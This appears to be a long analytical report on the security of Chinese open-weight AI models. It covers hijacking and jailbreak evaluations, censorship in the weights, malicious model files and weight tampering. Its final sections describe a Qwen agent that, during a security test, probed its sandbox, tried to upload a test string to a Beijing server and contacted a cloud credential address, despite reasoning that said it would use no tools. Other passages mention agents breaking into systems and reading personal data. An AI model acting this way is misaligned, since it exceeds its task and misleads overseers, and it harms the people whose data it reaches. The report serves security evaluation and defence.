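Claude's result does not show that American models are free of this problem. Booz Allen's chart compares Chinese models writing code for a foreign government with an American model writing code for the U.S. government. The equivalent test for Claude would use a client sensitive in the United States, such as a Chinese military contractor or Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

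American models react to geopolitical cues in other tasks. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to rate policies and varied which government endorsed them. When the models also had to justify their scores, GPT-5 gave an average of 82.2 out of 100 to policies endorsed by the American government and 70.2 to those endorsed by the Chinese government. Claude Sonnet's averages were 72.0 and 53.9. Rating policies is very different from writing code, so these results are only a reason to test whether such cues also affect code security.

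Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test on code, in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*. They gave 1,055 programming puzzles to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The prompts described the user as Brazilian, Indian or Spanish, as a man, woman or non-binary person, and as a junior or senior developer, 18 combinations in all. The baseline was a neutral prompt.

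Gemini solved 67.6% of the puzzles with the neutral prompt and slightly fewer with each of the 18 descriptions. Only one drop was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, 3.6 points for a junior, non-binary Indian developer. GPT-OSS scored 3.4 to 5.7 points higher with every description than with the neutral prompt. That may be partly an artefact, because it lost more answers to length limits with the neutral prompt than with any description. Irrelevant details about a user can therefore change the code that American models write, and the direction of the effect can differ between models.

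Gupta and colleagues found no systematic pattern in security. A scanner flagged 40 minor issues in about 20,000 Gemini programs and 916 issues in about 16,000 GPT-OSS programs. The GPT-OSS count ranged from 34 to 71 per description, compared with 48 for the neutral prompt. Reporting only the worst case would show a 48% rise, similar to CrowdStrike's headline figure. Part of that rise comes from the larger number of usable programs, and chance could explain the rest. The study only partly substitutes for the missing comparison, because puzzles offer few opportunities for security flaws and none of the descriptions is politically sensitive in the United States.

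A better test would give Chinese and American models the same security-related tasks with several kinds of client. Some would be sensitive in China, some in the United States, and some merely obscure, such as a dairy cooperative in Bhutan. The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Chinese model, client sensitive in China | American model, client sensitive in the US | Either model, obscure but harmless client |
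|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate weakening by a Chinese lab | Less secure | No change | No change |
| Side effect of training against certain groups or views | Less secure | Probably less secure | No change |
| Unusual wording or thin training data | Less secure | Less secure | Less secure |
| Chance | No consistent change | No consistent change | No consistent change |

The testers would need several wordings of each cue and a judge that cannot see who the client is. They would also need more data per prompt than either company seems to have had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% in each of 20 comparisons, they would need about 780 responses per cue, preferably from many different tasks.

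The results might still not show whether the extra flaws are deliberate or a side effect, because Chinese political training could have effects that American training does not. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government, and measured how changing it affects answers to 30 sensitive questions. To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could suppress this pattern and repeat the Tibet test. If the extra flaws disappeared, a side effect of political training would be more likely, although a deliberate trigger might depend on the same pattern.

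Some of the data for the missing comparison may already exist. CrowdStrike says it sent 30,250 prompts to each model, including the Western ones, and its cues included the Islamic State. But it published only baseline vulnerability rates for two of those Western models. Booz Allen's design included having Claude write code for a Chinese central government agency, and the company has not published that result either.

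## Tests of political content and of resistance to attack

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has tested Chinese models for problems that appear regardless of who the user is. It has measured how often the models repeat Communist Party claims and how easily attackers can manipulate them, usually comparing them with American models. Some Chinese models resist attacks very badly, but the results differ from lab to lab. Political censorship is deliberate and comes with the weights, though it matters in only some of the products built on them.

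### DeepSeek against four American models

NIST's evaluation, published in September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

One part of NIST's evaluation measured agent hijacking, in which an agent given a legitimate task, such as summarizing a user's email, carries out instructions planted in the material it reads. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login credentials, all in a simulated environment.

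Hijacking rates depend heavily on which attacks the testers use. In January 2025, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest one the testers developed worked 81% of the time. The 12-fold gap was therefore measured with one set of attacks and could be larger or smaller with another.

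CAISI also tested jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user. It combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique and counted how many each model answered. R1-0528 answered 94%, and the American models answered 8%. Hijacking is usually more serious for a company than jailbreaking, because it harms the company and its customers, while a jailbreak mainly lets a customer misuse the company's chatbot.

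CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, and counted how often the answers repeated misleading party narratives. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American ones. TechRepublic puts the rate for V3.1 at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. The fourfold gap fits V3.1's answers in Chinese, but the gap in English was closer to double.

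### Later evaluations

CAISI has not published the same set of tests for any later Chinese model, so its reports do not show whether a particular lab is improving.

| Model and date of report | Agent hijacking | Jailbreaks | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | R1-0528 12 times more likely than American models to obey | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, American models 8% | Four times as many as American models |
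| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | No public attack succeeded | Refused most malicious hacking requests | Not reported |

For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used a larger set of questions and scored each answer by the percentage of party talking points it agreed with. In Chinese, Kimi agreed with roughly a quarter of them, about the same as R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Because the questions changed, these scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones for V3.1. An English-only product would inherit much less of this slant than one that serves Chinese speakers.

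CAISI reported only on ability and cost when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. FAR.AI, an American non-profit, tested the model's safeguards soon afterwards. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three fairly simple attacks got round its refusals 98 to 100% of the time. One was a jailbreak that someone had already published for DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. It worked unchanged on V4 Pro, so DeepSeek had evidently left a publicly known weakness in place. The jailbreak required only typing a message, so a customer of a public chatbot could use it.

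Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test in which the agent worked with simulated emails, calendar events and documents containing hidden instructions. CAISI used trial runs to choose the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks for each model and situation. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly devised new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, and CAISI concludes only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

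The American closed models had an advantage in these tests. CAISI ran them with their developers' filters, and ran the Chinese models as a company would if it hosted the weights and added nothing. That is a fair comparison of what customers get by default, but it does not separate the effect of the models from that of their filters. A company that hosts an open model can add its own filters.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit with no stated malicious purpose. It answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models.

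CAISI's next publication on a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measured how well the model can hack, not how well it resists attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%.

Moonshot then reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). When FAR.AI tested the model in November, it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% under attack (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026). GLM-5.2's better results therefore do not mean that Chinese models in general have become hard to jailbreak.

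### CAISI's place in the competition

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American technology. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and look for "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems. In NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described them as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that American AI "dominates".

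CAISI's published findings include some that favour the models it tested. It reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, that Kimi was relatively uncensored in English, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also committed in advance to a set of capability tests for V4 Pro, so it could not choose tests based on the results. FAR.AI's tests independently confirm that DeepSeek's refusals are easy to get round.

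CAISI's position probably has more effect on what it chooses to test. It has measured how often models repeat Chinese government narratives, but has published no equivalent test for American government narratives. Its hijacking test for GLM-5.2 is private, so developers cannot train their models to pass it, but outsiders cannot repeat it either.

### What weak resistance says about intent

General insecurity in a model gives a state little advantage because any attacker can exploit it, even without studying that model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was much less common.

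Open models from other countries have similar problems. In early 2025 the American technology company Cisco ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 harmful requests. DeepSeek R1 was the only model that failed to block any of them, SecurityWeek reported. But the program also succeeded 96% of the time against Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B, a difference of only two requests between the Chinese and American models. It succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's closed o1 model.

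Later that year, Cisco tested eight open-weight models with attacks spread over several messages. Success rates ranged from 26% against a very small version of Google's Gemma 3 to 93% against Mistral Large 2, a French model. Cisco attributed much of the variation to how much each developer had focused on safety rather than capability. This could also explain DeepSeek's results.

Safety work takes time and money, and refusing too much makes a model less useful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's investigators turned to open-weight models because closed American ones wrongly flagged their work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer can therefore have legitimate reasons to train a model to refuse less, but those reasons do not justify leaving it easy to hijack.

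Outsiders can't easily judge how much effort Chinese labs spend on safety. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many of them withhold details of their internal safety tests. Z.ai published no results of its own on hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, even though the model did fairly well in CAISI's tests. After the British security company Mindgard jailbroke two Kimi models in July 2026, Moonshot said that it was reviewing the findings and welcomed outside testing (Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*).

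The differences between Chinese labs' results do not suggest a government plan either, since all the labs are subject to the same intelligence law. Z.ai faces the most serious public allegations of military ties, yet its model resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models in CAISI's tests. DeepSeek did badly in those tests, though it seems to have had little direct state support.

A rough calculation shows how little a poor score should change anyone's mind. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a government told a lab to weaken its model, and that a model weakened on purpose would fail a hijacking test 90% of the time. If a model whose developer had merely neglected security would fail 80% of the time, a failed test raises the chance of deliberate weakening to

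(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 1.1%

These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever models often fail without having been sabotaged. A good score does not prove that a model has not been sabotaged either, because tests with public attacks would not reveal a backdoor with a secret trigger.

A company that builds an agent on an easily hijacked model has a security problem, whatever the cause. The model's refusals of criminal requests matter less to the company, because anyone who wants help with a crime can download an open model and remove its safeguards. CBS News quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" for this reason. Removing them endangers the public but does not change the copy on the company's servers.

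### Censorship in the weights

Chinese law openly requires political slant, but not poor security, in services offered to the Chinese public. Researchers have studied how much of the slant reaches people who run the weights themselves. *R1dacted* (2025) calls this "local censorship" and examines it in DeepSeek's R1 and V3 and in smaller models distilled from R1. According to the summary in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's censorship appears in several languages and carries over to the distilled models.

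A model may refuse a prompt on a political subject because of censorship or for safety reasons. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes distinguishing the two by removing the political content from the prompt and asking again. If the model then refuses less often, the political content was probably part of the reason.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared four Chinese models with five American ones, in versions from 2023 and 2025. They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions were drawn partly from Wikipedia pages the government had blocked and events it had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, the American models refused at most 2.8% of the time, while the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM, from the company now called Z.ai) and 60% (BaiChuan).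 DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time.

False answers are harder for users to notice than refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Other answers left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one model replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. However, two of the Chinese models gave completely inaccurate answers only about 8% of the time, no more often than some American models.

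Pan and Xu also asked the same questions in English to test whether the differences came from training data, since text from China has already passed through decades of censorship. All the models refused less often in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models remained larger than the gap between languages. Chinese models also refused much less on 30 topics that China does not censor heavily, so a general tendency to refuse cannot explain the results. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before China's 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the censorship, but regulation is still the most likely explanation because the law requires such censorship.

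*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift among Chinese models that interpret images, from refusing sensitive requests to answering them in the state's terms. Censorship may be getting harder to spot as a result, because a company that tests a model by counting refusals would miss this change.

American models also show some of Beijing's influence. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. No Chinese regulator controls how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models, but the text from which such models learn Chinese includes Chinese state media. A company that switches to an American model will avoid most of the refusals but may still get some slanted answers.

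### Removing the censorship

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer censored questions. It worked with experts to identify about 300 subjects that China censors, and built a classifier to find real user questions about them. It collected about 40,000 questions in several languages, paired them with factual answers and trained R1 on the pairs. Perplexity reported that the new model answered sensitive questions freely and did about as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning tests.

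Perplexity had an interest in this result because it was using R1 in its own search product. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager, Chris Wendler and colleagues tested a smaller R1 1776 model based on Llama. They found little censorship in the full-precision version, but refusals in line with the party's position reappeared when they ran a compressed copy. A company that removes censorship from a model therefore needs to repeat its tests on the copy it uses.

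Censored models often still contain the facts missing from their answers, which makes the censorship easier to undo. Training them on general examples of honesty makes them more truthful even about subjects the examples don't cover, though some false answers remain. Whoever retrains a model has to choose what counts as a factual answer, and so also gains influence over the model's politics. One retrained model, R1 1776, has an openly political name that refers to the year of American independence.

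### CTGT's test of a distilled model

A company can also use a Chinese model to train another model, a process called distillation, without putting the Chinese model's weights into a product. CTGT, a San Francisco company that customizes AI models, tested whether this passes on censorship. In July 2026 it used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train versions of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS for financial work. In one example reported by Semafor, the DeepSeek model was asked about detention camps for Uyghurs and claimed there was no evidence they existed. The distilled model answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

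The full test used 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with one about a similar subject elsewhere. One pair covered the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. This design separates reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss atrocities in general. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, by CTGT's founder Cyril Gorlla (writing as cgorlla), explains that four AI judges scored every answer from 0 to 100. Their scores agreed closely with 96 human ratings. On the main political questions, DeepSeek's answers about China differed from its answers about other countries by 45 points. Every distilled model stayed within one point of the American model it started from.

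DeepSeek's gap was about seven standard deviations from chance, so one standard deviation was roughly 6.5 points. If the distilled models' scores were equally noisy, the test could miss it if a quarter of the censorship had transferred. The scores were probably less noisy, because each distilled model could be compared with its starting point on identical questions. These figures make large-scale transfer very unlikely.

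The main limitation is the training data, which was about finance and contained nothing politically sensitive in China. Commenters on cgorlla's post objected that this made the result obvious. Gorlla replied that he had expected the result, but that companies usually distil models for narrow tasks like this one. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek also do not share a base model, which subliminal learning seems to require. CTGT plans to repeat the test with Qwen as the student.

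This probably explains why *R1dacted* and CTGT reached different results. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on a broad range of R1's answers, while CTGT used only financial ones. A developer that distils a general-purpose chatbot from a Chinese model's answers, including those about history and politics, should expect some of the censorship to carry over.

Semafor overstated the findings when it concluded that they undercut one of the US government's main concerns. CTGT tested a single pairing of models and did not test products that contain Chinese weights, such as Airbnb's customized Qwen and Cursor's Composer 2.

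CTGT also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells customized models to banks and other regulated companies, some of which hesitate to use anything derived from a Chinese model. It says the models it sells do not use Chinese ones. According to VentureBeat, in 2025 CTGT promoted its own method, which it said removed all of DeepSeek's censorship. CTGT has published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can check the result.

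### Products in which the slant would matter

Most business software rarely deals with Chinese politics. If one in 10,000 of the 80,000 daily exchanges with Airbnb's assistant raised a sensitive subject and 7% of those answers were slanted, the assistant would give about one slanted answer every two days. A news service that used the same model to summarize 80,000 articles a day, 2% of them on such subjects, would publish about 110 slanted summaries daily. The 7% is Kimi's score in English, which counts talking points, not answers, so it is only a rough guide for another model.

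The slant matters most where people rely on a model for information about the world, as in search engines, teaching tools, news summaries and research assistants for officials, especially when these tools work in Chinese. It can also affect translation and content moderation, where a model might soften a passage about Taiwan or flag a post about Tibet without the reader seeing the original.

Political slant could also matter in less obvious commercial uses. Semafor reports that financial firms worry about how a model would describe risks in China's property market. An importer could face a similar problem when using a model to check suppliers for forced labour in Xinjiang, where many Uyghurs live. If the model described that forced labour as a Western invention, it might clear a supplier that the importer is legally required to avoid.

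A coding assistant is much less exposed to false political claims, though it may refuse to write software for a banned group. DoorDash's code reviewer and a program that sorts invoices are even less likely to express a political view. For products like these, the model's resistance to hijacking matters more than its answers about Tiananmen Square.

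## Reported incidents involving downloaded models

Attackers and researchers have put malicious models on public hubs many times. In most documented cases, the danger came from the model's files rather than its learned behaviour. The most prominent report about learned behaviour came in October 2026, when a rival company caught one of Alibaba's Qwen models trying to upload a test string to Beijing. Nobody has shown that anyone planted this behaviour.

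### Malware in model files

Many older models come in files that use pickle, Python's standard method for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these can make Python call almost any function. An attacker can add an instruction that opens a connection to the attacker's own computer. That instruction runs when the victim loads the file, before the model processes any input.

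In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful code of this kind. One of them, from an account called baller423, opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the victim's machine, to an address on a South Korean research network. JFrog loaded the model on a decoy computer to see what the attacker would do, but received no commands before the connection closed a day later. The company thought the uploader might be another researcher, although researchers do not normally publish working attacks. It did not name a culprit or a victim.

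A year later ReversingLabs, another security company, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed, and named the case nullifAI. The uploader had put the malicious instruction at the start of each file and corrupted the rest, which made the scanner fail with an error. Python runs the instructions one at a time, so the malicious one runs before Python reaches the corrupted part. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of hearing about them. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the technique than a live attack, partly because their unusual compression kept the standard software from opening them normally. It did not identify who was responsible.

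ReversingLabs found a more serious case in May 2025. Someone had uploaded three packages to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and presented them as tools for Alibaba's AI services. Each contained a model file with no useful model in it, only code that stole information about the user and the machine. People or automated systems downloaded the packages about 1,600 times in less than a day. The code also looked for settings from a video-meeting program popular in China, so this was probably an attack on Chinese developers rather than an operation by Beijing.

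The number of models flagged as suspicious is larger than the number of confirmed cases. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned about 1.4 million repositories on Hugging Face and marked some 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious, a label that also covers unusual but harmless code. Some abuse of model hubs does not involve models. In January 2026 Bitdefender, a Romanian security company, reported that criminals were using Hugging Face to store thousands of variants of a malicious Android app.

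### Borrowed, stolen and abandoned names

Software usually fetches a model by its author's username and the model's name. If the author deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same username and upload a different model under the same model name. Programs that still use the old names will then download the new model.

Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, demonstrated this takeover in September 2025. They found models in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues whose original authors had left Hugging Face. They then registered the abandoned names and uploaded models containing a reverse shell. When they deployed these models in their own cloud accounts, they gained access to the environment in which the models ran. They also found thousands of public software projects that referred to models by names that could be taken over in the same way.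 Google began checking its catalogue daily for abandoned names. The researchers attacked no one else and reported no criminal use of the method.

In December 2023 the security company Lasso found more than 1,500 valid Hugging Face access keys in public code. Some allowed changes to repositories belonging to large organizations, including Meta's Llama 2 repository. A thief with such a key could have replaced the weights under the developer's name, even while the developer was still using the account. The owners revoked the keys after Lasso warned them, and Lasso did not report any misuse.

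These two demonstrations show how a bad model can reach its victims, and either route could deliver malicious code or altered weights. In July 2023, the French start-up Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. It uploaded the altered model under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in the original. The edited model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the real one on a standard test. Mithril announced what it had done, and Hugging Face disabled the copy. Of the hub cases described here, this is the only one in which the attack changed the model's learned behaviour, and researchers carried it out as a demonstration.

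### Why a safe file can contain an unsafe model

SafeTensors, the format that many developers now use instead of pickle, stops the attacks that JFrog and ReversingLabs found. A SafeTensors file lists the name, size and position of each block of weights, then stores the weights as raw numbers. The software that loads the file copies these numbers into memory without running any code from the file, although the numbers themselves can still be wrong.

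SafeTensors does not protect against harmful behaviour trained into a model, because the software has to load the model's weights unchanged. If someone has trained a model to leak passwords when its input contains a certain phrase, it will still do so after conversion to SafeTensors.

In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack a Hugging Face service that converted old model files to SafeTensors, then use the service's trusted account to propose altered models to other people's repositories. The altered models would be in a safe format and would pass a scan for malicious code. Some models also need extra Python files from their repository to run. SafeTensors does not cover those files, and a user who agrees to run them is trusting whoever wrote them. SafeTensors also does not protect against tampering with the prompt template shipped with a model,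 an attack that researchers have demonstrated.

PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, has also become stricter. Since January 2025 it has by default refused pickle files that try to call unapproved functions. Three months later its developers disclosed that attackers could bypass the same restriction in older versions. This was an ordinary software bug, and an update fixes it for anyone who installs it.

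No comparable update exists for learned behaviour. *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, the company Chaos Labs' account of its own demonstration, points out that an analyst can work out what permissions a suspicious piece of code has, but nobody can do this with weights. Scanners for learned backdoors are also much less reliable than a program that searches a file for forbidden instructions.

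Hubs scan millions of model files for malicious code, and an analyst who finds some can publish it as proof. These scans would not detect a model whose weights had been altered to write slightly worse code for one customer. The known cases are therefore better evidence of how often people hide malware in model files than of how often they tamper with weights.

### Qwen's attempted upload

On 23 October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, was running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next through a Microsoft test for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. The model, released in August, previews the architecture planned for Qwen4. The test required it to write a rule that detects malicious file downloads.

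Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to a storage bucket (an online folder) on Alibaba's cloud service in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the internet.

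Three days later, Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which presents the incident as a challenge to the "comforting idea" that data cannot leave a company that runs the weights on its own servers. Agents with an open internet connection could always send data out, but the incident is still a useful example because the model tried to contact an outside server without anyone asking it to.

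Cohere said that on a developer's laptop the request would have reached the foreign server "before anyone noticed". The file may still not have been delivered, because cloud storage services normally reject an upload if the bucket does not exist or does not accept files from strangers. Even a rejected request would have revealed the machine's internet address, and an agent that tries to upload a test string might also try to upload more valuable data.

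The address also does not establish who the recipient is. Alibaba rents cloud storage to customers, as Amazon and Google do, so a bucket in its Beijing data centre could belong to Alibaba, to one of its customers or to nobody. If a model kept inventing the same unclaimed name, a criminal with no connection to Alibaba could register it and receive any files sent there.

### How often it happens

The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions across Cohere's tests, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see as many as 100 attempts:

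10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

A firm whose agents take 10,000 actions a week would see at most one every ten weeks or so.

Such a low rate is hard to measure. If Cohere saw one upload in about 100,000 actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. The large service would then see between 3 and 560 attempts a week. The rate also depends on the tasks. Cohere was running security tests, in which file transfers and suspicious servers come up constantly. An agent that sorts invoices might never do anything similar.

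Low rates also make the finding difficult to repeat. Another team would have to run about 300,000 actions to be 95% confident of seeing at least one upload at a rate of 1 in 100,000. When Cohere gave the model the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

To find out what had triggered the upload, Cohere used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of a model's output and letting the model finish it. Cohere gave Qwen the start of its own network command and sampled hundreds of completions. In 23 to 36% of them, the model contacted 169.254.169.254, an internal address from which machines on the big American cloud services collect temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, although the sandbox contained none.

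When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share containing a server on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common of these servers was an Alibaba file service.

These increases are less dramatic than they sound, because a command to save a download makes little sense without an address to download from. If every watchlist server counts as a web address, the watchlist's share of the addresses rose only from about an eighth to a quarter. A download also brings data in rather than sending it out. The quarter share is more informative than the increases, because it suggests that Qwen leans towards certain servers when it has to name one.

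Critics objected that prefilling steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs. A simple formula makes the objection precise:

P(unrequested upload) = P(model starts the command) × P(it sends data to an outside server, once it has started)

Prefilling sets the first probability to 1, so it can provide evidence only about the second. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without prefilling. This is true and important, but any estimate of the first probability still depends on very few events.

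### Replays and published traces

When developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw traces (records of what the model wrote and did) on Hugging Face, with a script for reproducing the behaviour. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, one initially sceptical researcher reviewed the traces and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses. The researcher found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that Qwen was deliberately hiding its intent.

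The Israeli security company Check Point replayed the incident in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), published on 29 October. Wes (2026) gives the main results in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. Check Point cut off the recorded command just before the destination and let the model complete it 64 times. The model produced 52 different hosts (server names or addresses), some of which were invalid or seemed to be on the local machine.

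There were 52 different hosts in 64 attempts, so no host can have appeared more than 13 times. A backdoor designed to send files to one fixed address should have been far more consistent, since the model received the same text each time. The variety is also evidence against the simplest innocent explanation, that Qwen had memorized one bucket from its training. It seems more likely that the model had learned that an upload command needs a plausible destination and generated one.

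In another experiment, Check Point started the replay earlier and swapped the order of two transfer tools, curl and wget, in the command that checks whether they are installed. The swap changed how often the model later wrote a network command with curl. Such a small edit would not normally affect a well-made trigger, although someone could build a fragile one.

Both experiments begin after the model has started using a tool, as Check Point acknowledges, so they don't measure how often a fresh request for a detection rule would lead to an upload. Testers could estimate this rate by running the same task from the beginning several hundred times. If none of 300 runs produced an upload, they could be 95% confident that the rate for that task is below about 1%.

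### A training habit or a planted behaviour

Critics of the backdoor theory offer the model's training as an alternative explanation. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces and reward them for finishing tasks. The Indian Express explains that if Alibaba's practice tasks routinely stored files on the company's own cloud, the model would have learned to save files there by default. The test string fits this explanation, because programmers often check a storage connection by uploading a bit of text. Intruders run the same check, so the string does not rule out a backdoor.

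Cohere does not claim that Alibaba planted anything. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang said that the company's own models had developed odd habits in training and that it is "really hard to assign intention or motivation". The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* reports that Cohere's post offers two explanations, harmless remnants of training or a deliberate mechanism for calling home, and adds that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can say which is right.

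Only Alibaba can check its training records, but outsiders can test several other points on which the two explanations differ.

| Evidence | If someone planted it | If it is a training habit | The Qwen case so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | An address the planter controls, or a few of them | Many plausible addresses, some of them useless | 52 different hosts in 64 replays |
| What the model sends | Eventually something valuable, such as keys or customer files | Test strings and placeholders | A test string |
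| Trigger | A particular input sets it off reliably | It turns up occasionally in loosely similar tasks | The same prompt gave a normal answer the second time |
| Other models | Limited to models from the same source | Models from other labs do similar things, perhaps with their own cloud providers' addresses | Cohere has seen odd habits in its own models, but not necessarily this one |
| Training records | Examples with no legitimate purpose | Practice tasks that upload files to Alibaba's cloud | Not public |

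If the prompt for the detection rule had contained a reliable trigger, the second run should have gone wrong too. But a trigger could have appeared later in the first run, because an agent's input grows to include the results of earlier commands, which can differ between runs. The upload could also have been a misfire, in which a backdoor meant for some other input activated by mistake. The rarity of the upload therefore does not rule out a backdoor, and testers would have to look for conditions that make uploads common.

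The available evidence is better explained by a habit the model picked up in training than by deliberate spying. A spying tool that activates once in 100,000 actions, sends a meaningless string and makes up a different address on most attempts would collect almost nothing and might be discovered. A careful attacker could imitate such a habit as cover, but the tool would then be nearly as useless.

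Other companies' agents also do things nobody asked for. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Bot Mutiny reports that India's cybersecurity agency found that agents from several providers had reached live systems at Indian organizations during tests and read personal data. If an American model had tried to upload a test string to an Amazon server, few people would have suspected the US government of involvement.

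Qwen's actions did not match its written reasoning, but models often depart from their own plans, so such reasoning is not a reliable guide to what they will do next. The command was also visible in the logs, where Cohere found it. The mismatch still made the incident look more sinister, and CNA and IBTimes UK (*Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*) both ran headlines describing the model as acting "secretly".

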